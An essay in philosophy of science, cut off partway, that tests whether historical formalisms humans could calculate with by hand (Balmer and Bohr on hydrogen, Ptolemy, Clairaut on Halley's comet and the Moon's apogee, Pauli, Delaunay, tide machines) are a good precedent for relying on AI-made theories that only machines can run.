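# Why formalisms humans could compute with are a weak precedent for machine-only theories

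## What is the argument from past formalisms, and what is the objection to it?

Scientists have often worked with a theory before anyone could say what it meant. They had symbols, rules for combining them and correct predictions, but did not know why the rules worked, sometimes for decades. Some people cite this history to argue that if an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces a theory that predicts well but that no human understands, science has been in this position before and managed well. The objection is that some people could work out the older theories' predictions for themselves, whereas nobody could do so with a theory that only machines can use.

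### Hydrogen's red line

Hydrogen gas glows when a current passes through it, and a prism splits the glow into a few sharp lines, the strongest of them red. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a rule that fits their wavelengths. In modern notation it reads

1/λ = R(1/4 − 1/n²)

where λ is the wavelength, n is a whole number from 3 upwards and R is a constant, about 109,700 per centimetre. Put n = 3 for the red line. Then 1/4 − 1/9 = 5/36, so 1/λ is about 15,236 per centimetre and λ is about 656 nanometres, which is where the red line sits. Put n = 4 and the same arithmetic gives 486 nanometres, the blue-green line.

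Balmer had fitted the constant to the measurements, whereas the Danish physicist Niels Bohr calculated it. In *On the constitution of atoms and molecules*, Bohr (1913) started from Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom, in which electrons circle a small, heavy nucleus. This model could not explain why atoms keep their size, because under the electrodynamics of the day a circling electron constantly radiates energy and should spiral into the nucleus. Bohr assumed, without explaining why, that the electron has certain "stationary" orbits in which it does not radiate. He also assumed that ordinary mechanics holds inside these orbits but fails for the jumps between them, and that each jump gives off light with a frequency equal to the energy lost divided by Planck's constant, h.

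The rest is algebra. Bohr (1922), in *The Theory of Spectra and Atomic Constitution*, reprinted a lecture from December 1913 that goes through it. Balmer's rule suggests that removing the electron from the nth orbit takes an energy W = Rhc/n², with c the speed of light. Ordinary mechanics fixes how many times a second, ω, an electron of charge e and mass m goes round when its binding energy is W: ω² = 2W³/(π²e⁴m). Very large orbits lie close together in energy, and there Bohr required the new theory to agree with the old one, so that a jump to the next orbit down gives off light at the frequency of revolution. For large n the jump frequency is close to 2Rc/n³. Set that equal to ω and n cancels, leaving

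R = 2π²me⁴/(ch³)

Physicists had measured every quantity on the right-hand side by other means, and the value of R calculated from them agreed with the observed value to within experimental error. Bohr acknowledged to the audience that "nothing has been said here about how or why the radiation is emitted".

Bohr's equation and the rules for using it are a formalism, meaning a set of symbols and rules that people can use to calculate predictions, whatever they take the symbols to stand for. An interpretation is an account of what the symbols stand for and why the rules work. Bohr had part of one, since physicists knew what m and e meant but not why an electron in a stationary orbit didn't radiate. Deriving a prediction by hand means reaching it by steps that people carry out and can inspect, with paper, tables or simple aids. Calculating 656 nanometres from Bohr's formula with pencil and paper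 is an example.

### The precedent argument and the objection

The precedent argument generalises from cases like Bohr's:

1. Scientists in the past relied on formalisms that had no agreed interpretation.
2. It was reasonable of them to do so.
3. An AI-made theory that predicts well and that nobody understands is like those formalisms in the respects that matter.
4. So it is reasonable to rely on such a theory too.

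The most sympathetic version of the argument is based on the whole history of science, not on one lucky formula. Scientific progress has several times upset people's standards of explanation, and people changed the standards. Human expertise was never very transparent either, since skilled researchers often cannot say how they arrive at their best ideas. On this view, the strangeness of machine methods is the latest in a series of shocks, and there is no special reason to think today's sense of what is intelligible is final.

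The likeness in premise 3 is intuitive. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) compares recent neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights learned from data rather than set by a programmer) with Mayan calendars and the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek geared device. People used these to forecast eclipses without a concept of gravity. Shalyt and colleagues mean the comparison mostly as a warning, but a defender of the precedent argument could find it reassuring.

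Someone who presses the objection can grant premises 1 and 2. The quarrel is over the likeness:

- A. With the past formalisms, some people could derive the predictions by hand.
- B. That ability was part of what made it reasonable to rely on them.
- C. With a machine-only theory, a predictive framework that in practice only machines can run, check or apply to new cases, nobody has that ability.
- D. So the past formalisms are a weak precedent for machine-only theories.

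Even if the objection holds, there may be other good reasons to trust and use a machine-only theory, such as a long record of correct predictions, but those reasons would have to be enough without the precedent of Bohr. The objection also doesn't apply to everything an AI system discovers. Some programs search data for a short equation, and the result can be as easy to use as Balmer's rule. Shalyt and colleagues mention a candidate formula of this kind for the concentration of dark matter.

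Two papers from 2026 state versions of the worry. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) respond to the complaint that science loses understanding all the time. Few researchers, for example, compute by hand what their statistical software computes. They answer that when individuals gave up a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to other people whom colleagues could question, such as specialists, toolmakers and teachers, but an AI system can take over a task and leave no human who understands it. They add that earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can also do the checking and criticism that people would have used to catch its mistakes.

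Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, imagines a theory that no human derived, built on intermediate representations no human chose and validated in systems no human fully oversaw. Such a theory might predict correctly and still be beyond the reach of human scientific culture. Jeannot concedes that theories have always been technically hard, but argues that scientists could debate them, extend them and tell when they fail.

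Neither paper tests its account of the past against particular formalisms, and Heidari and Mohseni's answer depends heavily on the word "usually". The objection also depends on separating who came up with a theory from who can get predictions out of it, and Jeannot's description mixes the two. For example, people could use Balmer's rule just as easily if a machine had found it.

### When a difference spoils an analogy

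Premise B is where I'd expect most of the argument to turn, because no two cases are alike in everything.

 

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form of an argument by analogy. S resembles T in certain known respects and has a further feature Q, so T plausibly has Q too, or something like it. In the precedent argument, S is the past formalisms, T is machine-only theories, and Q is being reasonable to rely on. Some differences between the two cases plainly don't matter, such as the fact that Bohr was Danish and no AI system is. The form alone doesn't show whether the argument is good, since good and bad analogies share it.

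The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that an analogy fails once the target turns out to lack the source's essential properties or causal relations. For example, physicists had modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid, which is conserved as it flows. On Hesse's view, the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody can say what is essential without knowing what the analogy is for. A box differs from a rectangle in many essential ways, but the fact that a square has the largest area of any rectangle with the same perimeter is still a decent reason to guess that a cube has the largest volume of any box with the same surface area.

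Paul Bartha deals with this by first asking what connects the known features of the source, S, with Q. Whatever that connection depends on is critical, and the analogy fails if T lacks it.

The Encyclopedia also gives an example from legal precedent. In 1932 the House of Lords held that a maker of ginger beer owed a duty of care to a consumer who fell ill from a dead snail in the bottle. The consumer had had no chance to examine the contents. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair brought down a lift. But the principle did not cover a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine it and knew about the defects. Each case involved a defect and an injury, but the original ruling depended on the consumer's having had no chance to inspect the product, so this one difference was enough to block the precedent.

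Whether past formalisms are a good precedent for machine-only theories depends on why people relied on them. If people relied on them only because their predictions were correct, it doesn't matter that people could derive those predictions by hand. If it also mattered that people could work out a prediction, trace a wrong one to its source and see where the theory would stop working, then a machine-only theory lacks something critical. We can tell which explanation is right only from the details of actual cases.

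### Unexplained and opaque

Lacking an interpretation of a formalism is different from being unable to follow a calculation in it. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, describes the second problem. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, the steps that bear on whether the result is justified). The process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Bohr's derivation is opaque to a student who has not yet learned algebra, but not essentially opaque, because a few months of lessons would enable the student to follow it.

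By this test, Bohr's theory was transparent as a calculation. People could follow every step, even though nobody knew why the assumptions held. With a conventional computer weather forecast, physicists understand the equations for moving air, but no one can follow all the arithmetic that produces the forecast. A neural network that predicts without any explicit formula, as AlphaFold does for the shapes of proteins, can leave people without a full grasp of either the calculation or why it works.

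Humphreys later called the opacity of neural networks "representational opacity", which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains as meaning that no one can tell how the network represents the thing it predicts. Someone who followed every multiplication would still not know what the intermediate numbers stood for. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that opacity can also come from restricted access to a model, or may affect only some of its users. The objection does not rest on that sort of opacity, because a company could end it by publishing its code.

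Humphreys uses the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the general problem of how humans can understand and evaluate computational methods that go beyond their own abilities. It arises in what Humphreys calls the hybrid scenario, where machines carry out at least part of the science but the symbols and outputs still have to suit human users to some degree. In the automated scenario, machines do all of the science, and human cognitive limits no longer matter. A machine-only theory in use today would still be hybrid, because people ask the questions and act on the answers, but very little inside the theory would need to suit a human mind.

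Humphreys dates the break to the 1940s, though he does not insist on the exact date. Before then, theoretical science had no automated way to get from theory to prediction whose details were completely beyond human reach. The turning points were the first Monte Carlo calculations (which work by random sampling) on electronic computers, and John Mauchly's suggestion that the early computer ENIAC could handle difference equations as well as routine arithmetic. The philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss doubt that simulation raised new philosophical problems.

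If the dating is right, it poses a problem for both sides. Bohr's formula came before the break, as the objection requires. But the dating would also mean that science has relied for some eighty years on calculations nobody could follow, and that reliance may be a precedent for machine-only theories.

### Running, checking and applying

Deriving results by hand combines three abilities that machines can separate: running a theory (producing its output), checking it (establishing that the output is right), and applying it (fitting it to a new problem).

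Humans did all of these in Bohr's treatment of helium. Certain stars show a series of spectral lines that physicists had attributed to hydrogen, although Balmer's rule does not give them. Bohr applied his theory to a different system, a helium nucleus with twice the charge of hydrogen's and a single electron around it. Doubling the charge multiplies R by 4, which puts the lines very nearly where observers had found them. When this result was checked, the measured ratio was about 4.0016, and the excess over 4 was much larger than measurement error allowed. Bohr traced the excess to a simplification in the derivation, which had treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy. With realistic masses, the theory also gives 4.0016.

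With AI, people can check or use a result without being able to do the calculation or follow the reasoning behind it. A chemist who could never run a network's calculation can still make the molecule and measure it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that people can hardly read the AI proof of this famous conjecture about prime numbers, but that two organisations that work on proof-checking software have confirmed it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a possible future in which people routinely test, verify or use what a machine has made without the concepts to understand why it works.

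The objection is therefore weaker where people can still check, and strongest where they can do none of the three. Applying is the easiest of the three to overlook. People can check a prediction afterwards with an experiment, but they need more than that to decide beforehand whether a theory covers a new case. Bohr could decide this because he knew which symbol in the formula stood for the charge of the nucleus.

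### What "some people could derive the predictions" means

Premise A is ambiguous in three ways, and the objection stands or falls with the reading.

The first question is whether one person has to manage the whole derivation. A group should count, because when people divide up a long calculation, somebody can still answer for each step. Humphreys says of most simulations that no human "or group of humans" can reproduce them in practice, and he distinguishes this from large projects whose members together follow everything, though no single member does.

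The objection depends on what people can derive in practice, not just in principle. Humphreys quotes Manfred Stöckler's remark that people could in principle work out anything in a simulation without computers, and calls the suggestion a fantasy. A prediction has to arrive before the event, so a weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for forecasting. Also, if derivability in principle were enough, premise A would be true of Bohr's theory. But a sufficiently patient and long-lived person could then run a neural network too, so Bohr's theory would no longer contrast with machine-only theories.

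The last ambiguity is how many cases people must be able to derive. The premise has to be about some cases, presumably simple ones, because requiring all of them would be far too strong. Bohr could derive the spectrum of an atom with one electron, but he admitted in December 1913 that his theory had not yet explained any other spectra in detail. Humphreys notes that even with full quantum mechanics, chemists cannot calculate energy levels from first principles for any but the smallest molecules.

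Simple cases are valuable because they follow the same rules as hard ones. Someone who has worked through the hydrogen atom has used every part of Bohr's theory. Standard neural networks offer no comparable simple cases, because a network performs about as many operations on an easy input as on a hard one of the same size.

The objection is therefore strongest if we take premise A to be that, for each formalism offered as a precedent, some person or group could in practice derive at least the simple cases by hand. Premise C is then that no person or group can do even this for a machine-only theory.

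## What could people work out by hand in the historical cases, and what did that give them?

In four episodes, from Ptolemy's models of the planets to the first quantum-mechanical calculation of hydrogen, people could derive at least the simple cases by hand, as the objection requires. But the calculations were slow and often wrong, and they sometimes relied on numbers taken from observation.

### Ptolemy's planets and Halley's comet

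Around AD 150, Ptolemy of Alexandria published geometrical models of the heavens in which each planet moves around a small circle, whose centre moves around a larger circle centred slightly away from the Earth. Astronomers disagreed for some fourteen centuries about whether such circles existed, but they could use the models without settling the question.

The Sun is the simplest case because it has no small circle. The centre of its one circle is 1/24 of the radius away from the Earth. When the Sun is a quarter of the way round from its farthest point, it appears from Earth to lag behind its average position by 2°23′, the angle whose tangent is 1/24. Ptolemy tabulated these corrections, so an astronomer could look up the average position for the date and the correction, then subtract. A planet needed two corrections and some interpolation, which perhaps took a few minutes with practice.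 The predicted positions were usually within a degree or two of the true ones, though Mars could be several degrees out.

Predicting the return of Halley's comet took far more labour. Gravity was the uninterpreted part of the theory. Isaac Newton had given a law for how its strength falls off with the square of the distance, but he could not explain what caused it, and he thought it absurd that matter should act across empty space unaided. Edmond Halley had noticed that the comet came back after alternately 75 and 76 years, and attributed the difference to the pull of the planets. To predict the return more precisely, somebody had to calculate the movements of the comet and the planets round their orbits and add up the planets' effects on the comet.

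Alexis Clairaut, a Paris mathematician, recruited two friends to help calculate the return of Halley's comet: the astronomer Joseph Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute, a clockmaker's wife. They worked together at a table in the Luxembourg Palace for nearly five months, according to Grier's *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age* (2001). In November 1758 Clairaut announced that the comet would take about 618 days longer than on its previous circuit and would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759. It did so on 13 March. The astronomer Charles Messier, in *A Memoir, Containing the History of the Return of the Famous Comet* (1765), considered the prediction quite accurate.

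The one-month error was about 5 per cent of the 618 days that the three had set out to find. That is a fairer measure than 0.1 per cent of the full 76 years, since everyone already knew the comet took about that long. Clairaut had also warned in print that the date might be a month out. He knew that the method left out many small quantities, and it had missed by about as much on earlier returns. The result was also partly luck. Jack Ganssle mentions a later analysis that found several errors had cancelled, and the calculation left out Uranus and Neptune, which nobody yet knew of.

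### The Moon's apogee

The Moon's orbit is roughly an ellipse, and its apogee is the point farthest from the Earth. If only the Earth pulled on the Moon, with a force inversely proportional to the square of the distance, the ellipse would keep the same orientation. But the ellipse rotates, and the apogee makes a full circuit in a little under nine years. The obvious cause is the Sun, which pulls on the Earth and the Moon slightly differently.

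Newton had tried to calculate this motion and, in the version he published, got only half of it. On 15 November 1747 Clairaut told the Academy of Sciences in Paris that he got half as well. However often he repeated the calculation, the circuit took about 18 years. He concluded that Newton's law was wrong and proposed an extra term that mattered at the Moon's distance but almost vanished at the Sun's. (Historians disagree about the term: it is an inverse cube in Bodenmann (2010), in *The 18th-century battle over lunar motion*, and an inverse fourth power in Nauenberg (2015), in *The Reception of Newton's Principia*.)

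To get the first approximation, one assumes that the Moon follows the ellipse it would follow without the Sun, works out the Sun's disturbing pull at each point of that ellipse, and averages it over a month. On average the Sun slightly weakens the Earth's hold on the Moon, and weakens it more when the Moon is farther away. The Moon therefore has to go slightly more than once round to return to its apogee, so the apogee moves forward. The size of the effect depends on m, the length of the month divided by the length of the year, about 0.0748. The apogee advances by ¾m² of a full turn each month, or about 1.5 degrees, and at that rate would take 17.8 years to go round.

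The mistake is in the pretence. The Moon isn't on that ellipse, because the Sun has already pushed it off, speeding it up in some parts of the month and slowing it down in others. The Sun's pull on the Moon where it really is differs from its pull on the imaginary Moon. This is a correction to a correction, and a sensible person would guess that it is smaller than the first by another factor of m, so about 7 per cent. But the number in front of it happens to be large. In the modern series for the monthly advance, the terms run

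¾m² + (225/32)m³ + (4071/128)m⁴ + (265493/2048)m⁵ + …

and the second term is about 70 per cent of the first. Adding one term at a time gives these results:

| Terms kept | Time for the apogee to go round |
|---|---|
| m² only | 17.8 years |
| up to m³ | 10.5 years |
| up to m⁴ | 9.2 years |
| up to m⁵ | 8.9 years |
| Observed | 8.85 years |

Later terms lower the figure slightly, and terms for the tilt and eccentricity of the orbits raise it again. Clairaut's 1747 theory stopped at the equivalent of the first line, though he did not write the problem out as this series.

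The mistake was easy to make because the same approximation worked well for another part of the Moon's motion. The Moon's orbit is tilted, and the points where it crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit also move round. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Historical note*, Clairaut's first theory had these points and the apogee moving at the same rate, in opposite directions. The crossing points take 18.6 years to go round once, so the first approximation is only about 4 per cent out for them. Someone who saw that the same method gave only half the apogee's motion could reasonably suspect the law of gravity.

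Leonhard Euler, in Berlin, had independently found the same shortfall, and so did Jean le Rond d'Alembert in Paris. Their agreement made an arithmetic slip very unlikely, but the error came from an approximation that all three had made. Euler had considered the right cause. He knew that he had neglected several small terms that might speed up the apogee, but judged that they "would be far from sufficient" to close the gap.

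Like Clairaut, Euler thought the inverse-square law needed correcting, but he rejected Clairaut's version because the extra term would become too large for Mercury, which orbits close to the Sun. D'Alembert kept the law, since it had accounted for other irregularities in the Moon's motion, and suggested that a second force, perhaps magnetic, was also at work (*A Cassini pamphlet against Delambre on lunar libration and other issues*, 2025). The naturalist Buffon, who turned out to be right about the law, defended it on metaphysical grounds and had no calculation to support it.

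Clairaut found by calculating further that the old law was enough. According to the Victorian historian of science William Whewell, he discovered this while tracing the consequences of the changed law. On 17 May 1749 Clairaut announced in Paris that the inverse-square law accounted for the apogee after all, without revealing how. Euler, who badly wanted to know, got the Academy in St Petersburg to set the question for its next prize, and as one of the judges he received Clairaut's essay in February 1751. Bodenmann reports that Euler spent all of March checking it, then went back to his own lunar theory and this time reconciled it with the inverse-square law. D'Alembert reached the same result with a more careful analysis.

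This second agreement was less independent than the first, because Euler already knew the answer. It was still much better evidence, because the mathematicians had calculated the terms they had previously only guessed were small. Euler wrote to Clairaut that no one could have regarded the law as solidly established before this discovery.

Sailors needed the Moon's position to find their longitude, but they did not need it derived entirely from the law of gravity. In 1753 Tobias Mayer, an astronomer in Göttingen, published lunar tables accurate to about two arcminutes, good enough to fix a ship's longitude to within a degree. Mayer took the general form of the corrections from Euler's theory and adjusted their sizes to fit observations, so the tables could not show whether gravity explained all of the Moon's motion. As late as 1818 Pierre-Simon Laplace was proposing a prize for lunar tables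 based on the law of gravity alone. The best predictions of the period were therefore only partly derived from theory. The claim that people in the past could derive what they relied on needs qualifying, because they often fitted the last few decimal places to observations.

### Hydrogen from matrices

Pauli's calculation comes closest to what a defender of the precedent argument has in mind. In the summer of 1925 Werner Heisenberg proposed a mechanics in which an electron has no path. Its position is replaced by a matrix, an array of numbers with an entry for each pair of states the atom can be in. The order in which matrices are multiplied matters, so A times B need not equal B times A. Nobody could say what an electron was doing while the atom was in one of these states.

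Less than six months later Wolfgang Pauli (1926), in *On the Hydrogen Spectrum from the Standpoint of the New Quantum Mechanics*, derived Balmer's energy levels from the new rules. His method relied on the long-known fact that an elliptical orbit under an inverse-square pull does not turn, which is why the Moon's apogee would stay put without the Sun. A vector along the ellipse's long axis therefore stays constant, as do the energy E and the angular momentum L. Pauli was well placed to think of using this vector. *Göttingen and Quantum Mechanics* recounts that he had gone to Hamburg as assistant to Wilhelm Lenz, who used it in 1924 to treat hydrogen under the older quantum theory.

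Pauli replaced each of these quantities by its matrix. In modern notation, if K is the axis vector rescaled to the units of angular momentum, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, the multiplication rules lead to

L² + K² + ħ² = −me⁴/(2E)

The combinations ½(L + K) and ½(L − K) obey exactly the rules for angular momentum. The square of each can therefore only be j(j + 1)ħ², where j is 0, ½, 1, 1½ and so on, and j turns out to be the same for both. That makes L² + K² equal to 4j(j + 1)ħ², so the whole left-hand side is (2j + 1)²ħ². Since 2j + 1 can be any whole number from 1 upwards, call it n, and then

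E = −me⁴/(2ħ²n²)

Pauli used general rules meant for any atom to derive the same hydrogen energy levels as Bohr's formula, whereas Bohr had to assume special orbits. Pauli also treated hydrogen in electric and magnetic fields, and this removed a difficulty that the older theory had when the two fields were crossed.

The derivation was only as accurate as its assumptions. Pauli left out the corrections for relativity and did not calculate how bright the lines should be. Carl Eckart worked out hydrogen separately the same year, in *The Hydrogen Spectrum in the New Quantum Theory*, and did calculate a brightness ratio for two components of the red line. The ratio contradicted the measurements, and Eckart expected that a more elaborate model, with a rotating electron, would be necessary. Hydrogen was also close to the limit of what anyone could do this way, because matrix algebra was hard to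 use for anything more complicated, according to Chemistry World's *Celebrating 100 years of the Pauli exclusion principle*.

### Four benefits of deriving by hand

In these episodes, being able to derive the predictions also let people find errors, tell a bad law from a bad calculation, extend the theory to new cases and, in at least one instance, arrive at an interpretation they had lacked.

Finding errors is the most ordinary of these. Johann Bernoulli found a mistake in a proposition while working through Newton's *Principia*, and Newton corrected it in the next edition. Clairaut's one-month margin for the comet is a subtler example. He knew what the method left out, so he could warn of an error before anyone could know its exact size.

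The Moon's apogee shows how people told a bad law from a bad calculation. They listed what the calculation neglected, worked it out, and checked whether the gap between theory and observation closed, which it did. Euler concluded that when a calculation from Newton's law disagreed with observation, one should doubt the calculation before the law. Mercury shows why that advice is unsafe. Its closest point to the Sun advances by about 43 arcseconds a century more than the pull of the other planets can explain, and more careful calculation did not remove the excess. In the 1890s the American astronomer Simon Newcomb resorted to changing the law. Duncombe and Seidelmann's *Planetary theories and observational data* describes how he raised the exponent of distance in Newton's law from 2 to 2.0000001612 to fit the planets' motions. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity explained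 the excess without adjusting anything. The same procedure thus supported Newton's law for the Moon and counted against it for Mercury, which is good evidence that it was a real test.

Extending a theory means applying it to cases where nobody has yet compared it with observations. Euler turned from the Moon to the way Jupiter and Saturn disturb each other, Clairaut turned to the comet, and Pauli did calculations for hydrogen in crossed electric and magnetic fields. Each knew which quantities in the equations had to change and which assumptions might stop holding. Euler could also reject Clairaut's new law by applying it to Mercury, which Clairaut had not been thinking about.

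Max Born's 1926 work is the main example of an interpretation that came out of a calculation. Born used the wave equation that Erwin Schrödinger had published earlier that year to study what happens when an electron hits an atom. The calculation starts with a flat wave travelling towards the atom. It ends with that wave plus another one, which spreads out from the atom in every direction but is stronger in some than in others. But in an experiment each electron goes off in just one direction. Born concluded that the strength of the wave in a given direction fixes the probability that the electron goes that way. He first made the probability proportional to the wave's amplitude, then corrected this to its square in a footnote added in proof. The correction was necessary because a probability cannot be negative or complex, as an amplitude can.

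Born had other prompts, including Einstein's earlier idea that a wave field might guide particles of light, so we can't credit the interpretation to the calculation alone. But Schrödinger had derived hydrogen's energy levels from the same equation without arriving at Born's rule. Unlike a collision, an atom in a single energy level does not force anyone to ask where the electron will go next.

Strictly speaking, these benefits depended rather little on calculating by hand. Clairaut could have used a computer to add up the later terms and would have learned the same thing about Newton's law. But he needed a list of the terms, with some idea of what each stood for and which ones he had dropped. Calculating by hand guaranteed that somebody had such a list, because nobody can work through a term without knowing it is there. The benefits therefore support the objection to theories whose steps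 people can't inspect, but not an objection to using a machine to carry out steps that people have laid down.

### How reliable was the hand work?

The longest derivation in this history is the theory of the Moon by the French astronomer Charles Delaunay. He kept every quantity as an algebraic symbol until the end, so that anyone could later put in better measurements without repeating the derivation. The derivation took 20 years. The result filled 1,800 pages in two volumes, published in 1860 and 1867, and contained about 800 trigonometric terms. According to Allan Olley's *A task that exceeded the technology*, the theory was accurate to about one arcsecond, though nobody had a set of predictions from it until 1911.

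In *Note on the Lunar Theory* (1892), the mathematician Arthur Cayley described the obvious way to check Delaunay's lunar theory, which is to put the final formulas back into the equations of motion and see whether the equations hold. He added that nobody could really hope to see this done, because it would take more work than deriving the results had. George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, had tried to improve lunar theory by a similar substitution in the 1880s, but he gave up after finding an error in his own calculations.

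In 1970 Deprit, Henrard and Rom, three researchers at Boeing, compared Delaunay's formulas term by term with a lunar theory they had derived by computer. Their 1971 paper, *Analytical Lunar Ephemeris*, listed 49 corrections to the Moon's longitude, 45 to its latitude, four to the motion of the perigee (the point opposite the apogee), three to the motion of the crossing points and none to the formula for its distance. The longitude has 460 trigonometric terms, each multiplied by a series of coefficients, and 38 of these terms contained a mistake. The latitude had mistakes in 35 of its 423 terms, which is also about one in twelve. Delaunay had added some still finer terms to the longitude, and most of these were wrong.

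This is not a bad record for one person working alone, and Deprit and colleagues called the errors "relatively very few in number". The theory was still one of the two best of its time, presumably because most of the faulty terms were small. But it falls well short of a derivation that somebody has inspected and found to be correct. The errors stood in print for decades, and people who looked for them did not always correct them successfully. In the 1890s Ernest Brown, a British mathematician who later produced his own lunar theory, noticed that one of Delaunay's coefficients was wrong. Its numerator was 73,423 and Brown proposed 73,413, but the computer gave 72,873.

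Even so, people could locate the mistakes. The Boeing group traced some of them to a single faulty addition at an earlier stage. Deprit and colleagues made the comparison to test their own program, because a separate test would have required another large programming job. Where their terms matched Delaunay's, the agreement was evidence for both, since a nineteenth-century astronomer and a 1970 computer program are unlikely to make the same mistake. The advantage of deriving by hand was that the errors were in identifiable places where someone else could find them, though it was no more reliable than using a machine.

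### Seeing the consequences without calculating

*A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) bases understanding on having a feel for what a theory implies, rather than on being able to follow a derivation. By its criterion, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without performing exact calculations. Whether a theory meets this criterion depends on the context and can change over time. De Regt later developed the idea in a book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, and a review of it in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that the context is chiefly a matter of the scientists' skills. The reviewer mentions the worry that an appeal to context could excuse almost anything, but credits de Regt with making the criterion specific enough to be useful.

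People could easily work out consequences of Ptolemy's models by hand. In these models, a planet moves around a small circle while that circle travels around the Earth. On the near side of the small circle, the planet moves backwards relative to the larger motion, so it should appear to reverse against the stars. It should also look brightest then, because it is closest to the Earth. Planets such as Mars do reverse, and they are brightest when they do.

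Halley met the criterion for the comet. The comet had passed close to Jupiter in the summer of 1681 and stayed near it for months. Halley judged that this alone would delay the next return considerably, and expected it at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. He reached this qualitative consequence of Newton's law without a full calculation, and he was nearly right. The three calculators added a date with a margin of error. D'Alembert complained that their work was "more laborious than deep" and added nothing to the understanding of comets. His complaint is fair by de Regt and Dieks's standard, since most of the understanding came from Halley.

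The Moon's apogee fits less well. A physicist can see, roughly as above, that the Sun partly offsets the Earth's pull on the Moon and so drives the apogee forward. But nobody could see that the second correction would nearly double the first, and even Euler, whose intuition for such problems was as good as anyone's, guessed wrong. Newton's theory was therefore intelligible by this criterion, but judging whether it was true required a number that intuition could not supply.

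Matrix mechanics was the opposite case. Pauli could derive the hydrogen spectrum from it in January 1926, but probably no one could look at the matrices and see what an atom would do. Schrödinger's wave version, published that spring, changed this. A wave confined to a small region can vibrate only in certain patterns, as a guitar string does, so one expects separate energy levels before calculating any. By De Regt's later wording, a theory need only be intelligible in at least one of its representations, and quantum mechanics met that criterion within the year.

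For a few months, then, physicists could derive results from a theory that was hardly intelligible, even by a fairly generous standard. This supports the objection, which requires only that people could derive results. The episode also suggests that intelligibility cannot fully replace derivation. People who work with an opaque program for years may learn to guess its outputs, but they are generalising from past outputs, whereas Halley reasoned from the law of gravity to a case that nobody had observed.

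### Did anyone rely on machine-only predictions before 1940?

Before calculating machines, a formalism that nobody could calculate with gave no predictions, so nobody would have adopted it. The claim that people could derive results from past formalisms is therefore close to true by default, and we should expect few counterexamples. An argument that relies heavily on this claim would be stronger if it relied instead on the benefits of deriving results.

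Tide-predicting machines are the best place to look for an exception. The height of the tide at a port is close to a sum of regular waves, each with a rhythm set by the motion of the Moon or the Sun:

height = average level + A₁cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + A₂cos(ω₂t + φ₂) + …

The rhythms ω come from astronomy. The sizes A and the timings φ depend on the shape of the coast and the sea floor, so people worked them out from past measurements at the port, preferably a year of hourly readings. In 1873 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had a machine built to add the waves together. According to Helen Mair Rawsthorne, the British Association for the Advancement of Science paid for it because the association had decided that hand calculation alone was no longer adequate. A later Kelvin machine added ten waves and, according to a description quoted by Stony Brook University, could calculate a year's tides for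 any port in about four hours.

The US Coast Survey predicted tides from tables and curves until 1884 and by machine from 1885. NOAA's *History of Tidal Analysis and Prediction* explains that without a machine, summing the waves "would involve too much labor to be of practical service". Calculating hourly heights at one port for a year, with ten waves, takes 87,600 cosines, which is 1,460 hours of work at one minute each.

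By the 1880s a government was publishing tide predictions that it did not think people could practically produce by the same method. This doesn't refute the historical claim, which is only that people could work out simple cases by hand. A clerk can find the height of the tide at one chosen moment by looking up ten cosines, multiplying and adding. The steps are the same as the machine's, and the answer is just as good. The British tidal service NTSLF records that when predictions began at Bidston Observatory, near Liverpool, in 1924, staff first did them by hand. The tide machine saved an enormous amount of labour, but its users could understand every step and do it themselves.

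The fitted sizes and timings are a better reason for hesitation, because nobody derived them from the law of gravity. In that respect they resemble Mayer's lunar coefficients, or even the weights of a neural network. But each port had only a couple of dozen such numbers, and a tidal analyst could say what each one meant.

Lunar theory is a harder case. Brown finished his theory of the Moon in 1908, after 14 years, and in 1919 published 660 pages of tables for using it. The astronomer Leslie Comrie, who ran the production of Britain's nautical tables, estimated that two people working from them could produce two positions a day, which was barely fast enough to keep up with the Moon. Comrie moved the job to punched-card machines. In the 1930s Wallace Eckert, an astronomer at Columbia University, used similar machines to check Brown's formulas by putting them back into the equations of motion,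 which involved keeping track of thousands of terms. Cayley had thought nobody would make this kind of check for Delaunay's theory, and Airy had abandoned it. Olley reports that before Brown died in 1938, Eckert was able to tell him that the theory basically agreed with Newton's laws.

This falls short of a machine-only theory, although it seems that in practice only a machine could complete the check. Brown had derived the formulas by hand, and Eckert used the cards only for algebra and arithmetic that a person could repeat for any suspicious-looking term. People had begun to lose the ability to check a whole lunar theory at once, but judging by Delaunay's errors, they had never had much of that ability.

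## Had science already come to rely on calculations nobody could do by hand?

It had, well before machine learning. Since the 1950s, forecasters, physicists and mathematicians have relied on calculations that no group of people could have finished by hand in any useful time. So people could not always derive the predictions they relied on. But people had written down the theory or argument behind each calculation, and they could usually check the program against a simple case they had worked out themselves or against a second program.

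### Richardson's weather forecast

The borderline case is a weather forecast that Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician, calculated by hand while driving ambulances in France during the First World War. Richardson divided the atmosphere into columns about 200 km across. He replaced the smooth changes in the equations of motion with differences between neighbouring columns and between one time and the next, which turns calculus into a very long list of additions and multiplications. Starting from the weather observed at 7 a.m. on 20 May 1910, he worked out how the pressure and wind at two points would change over six hours.

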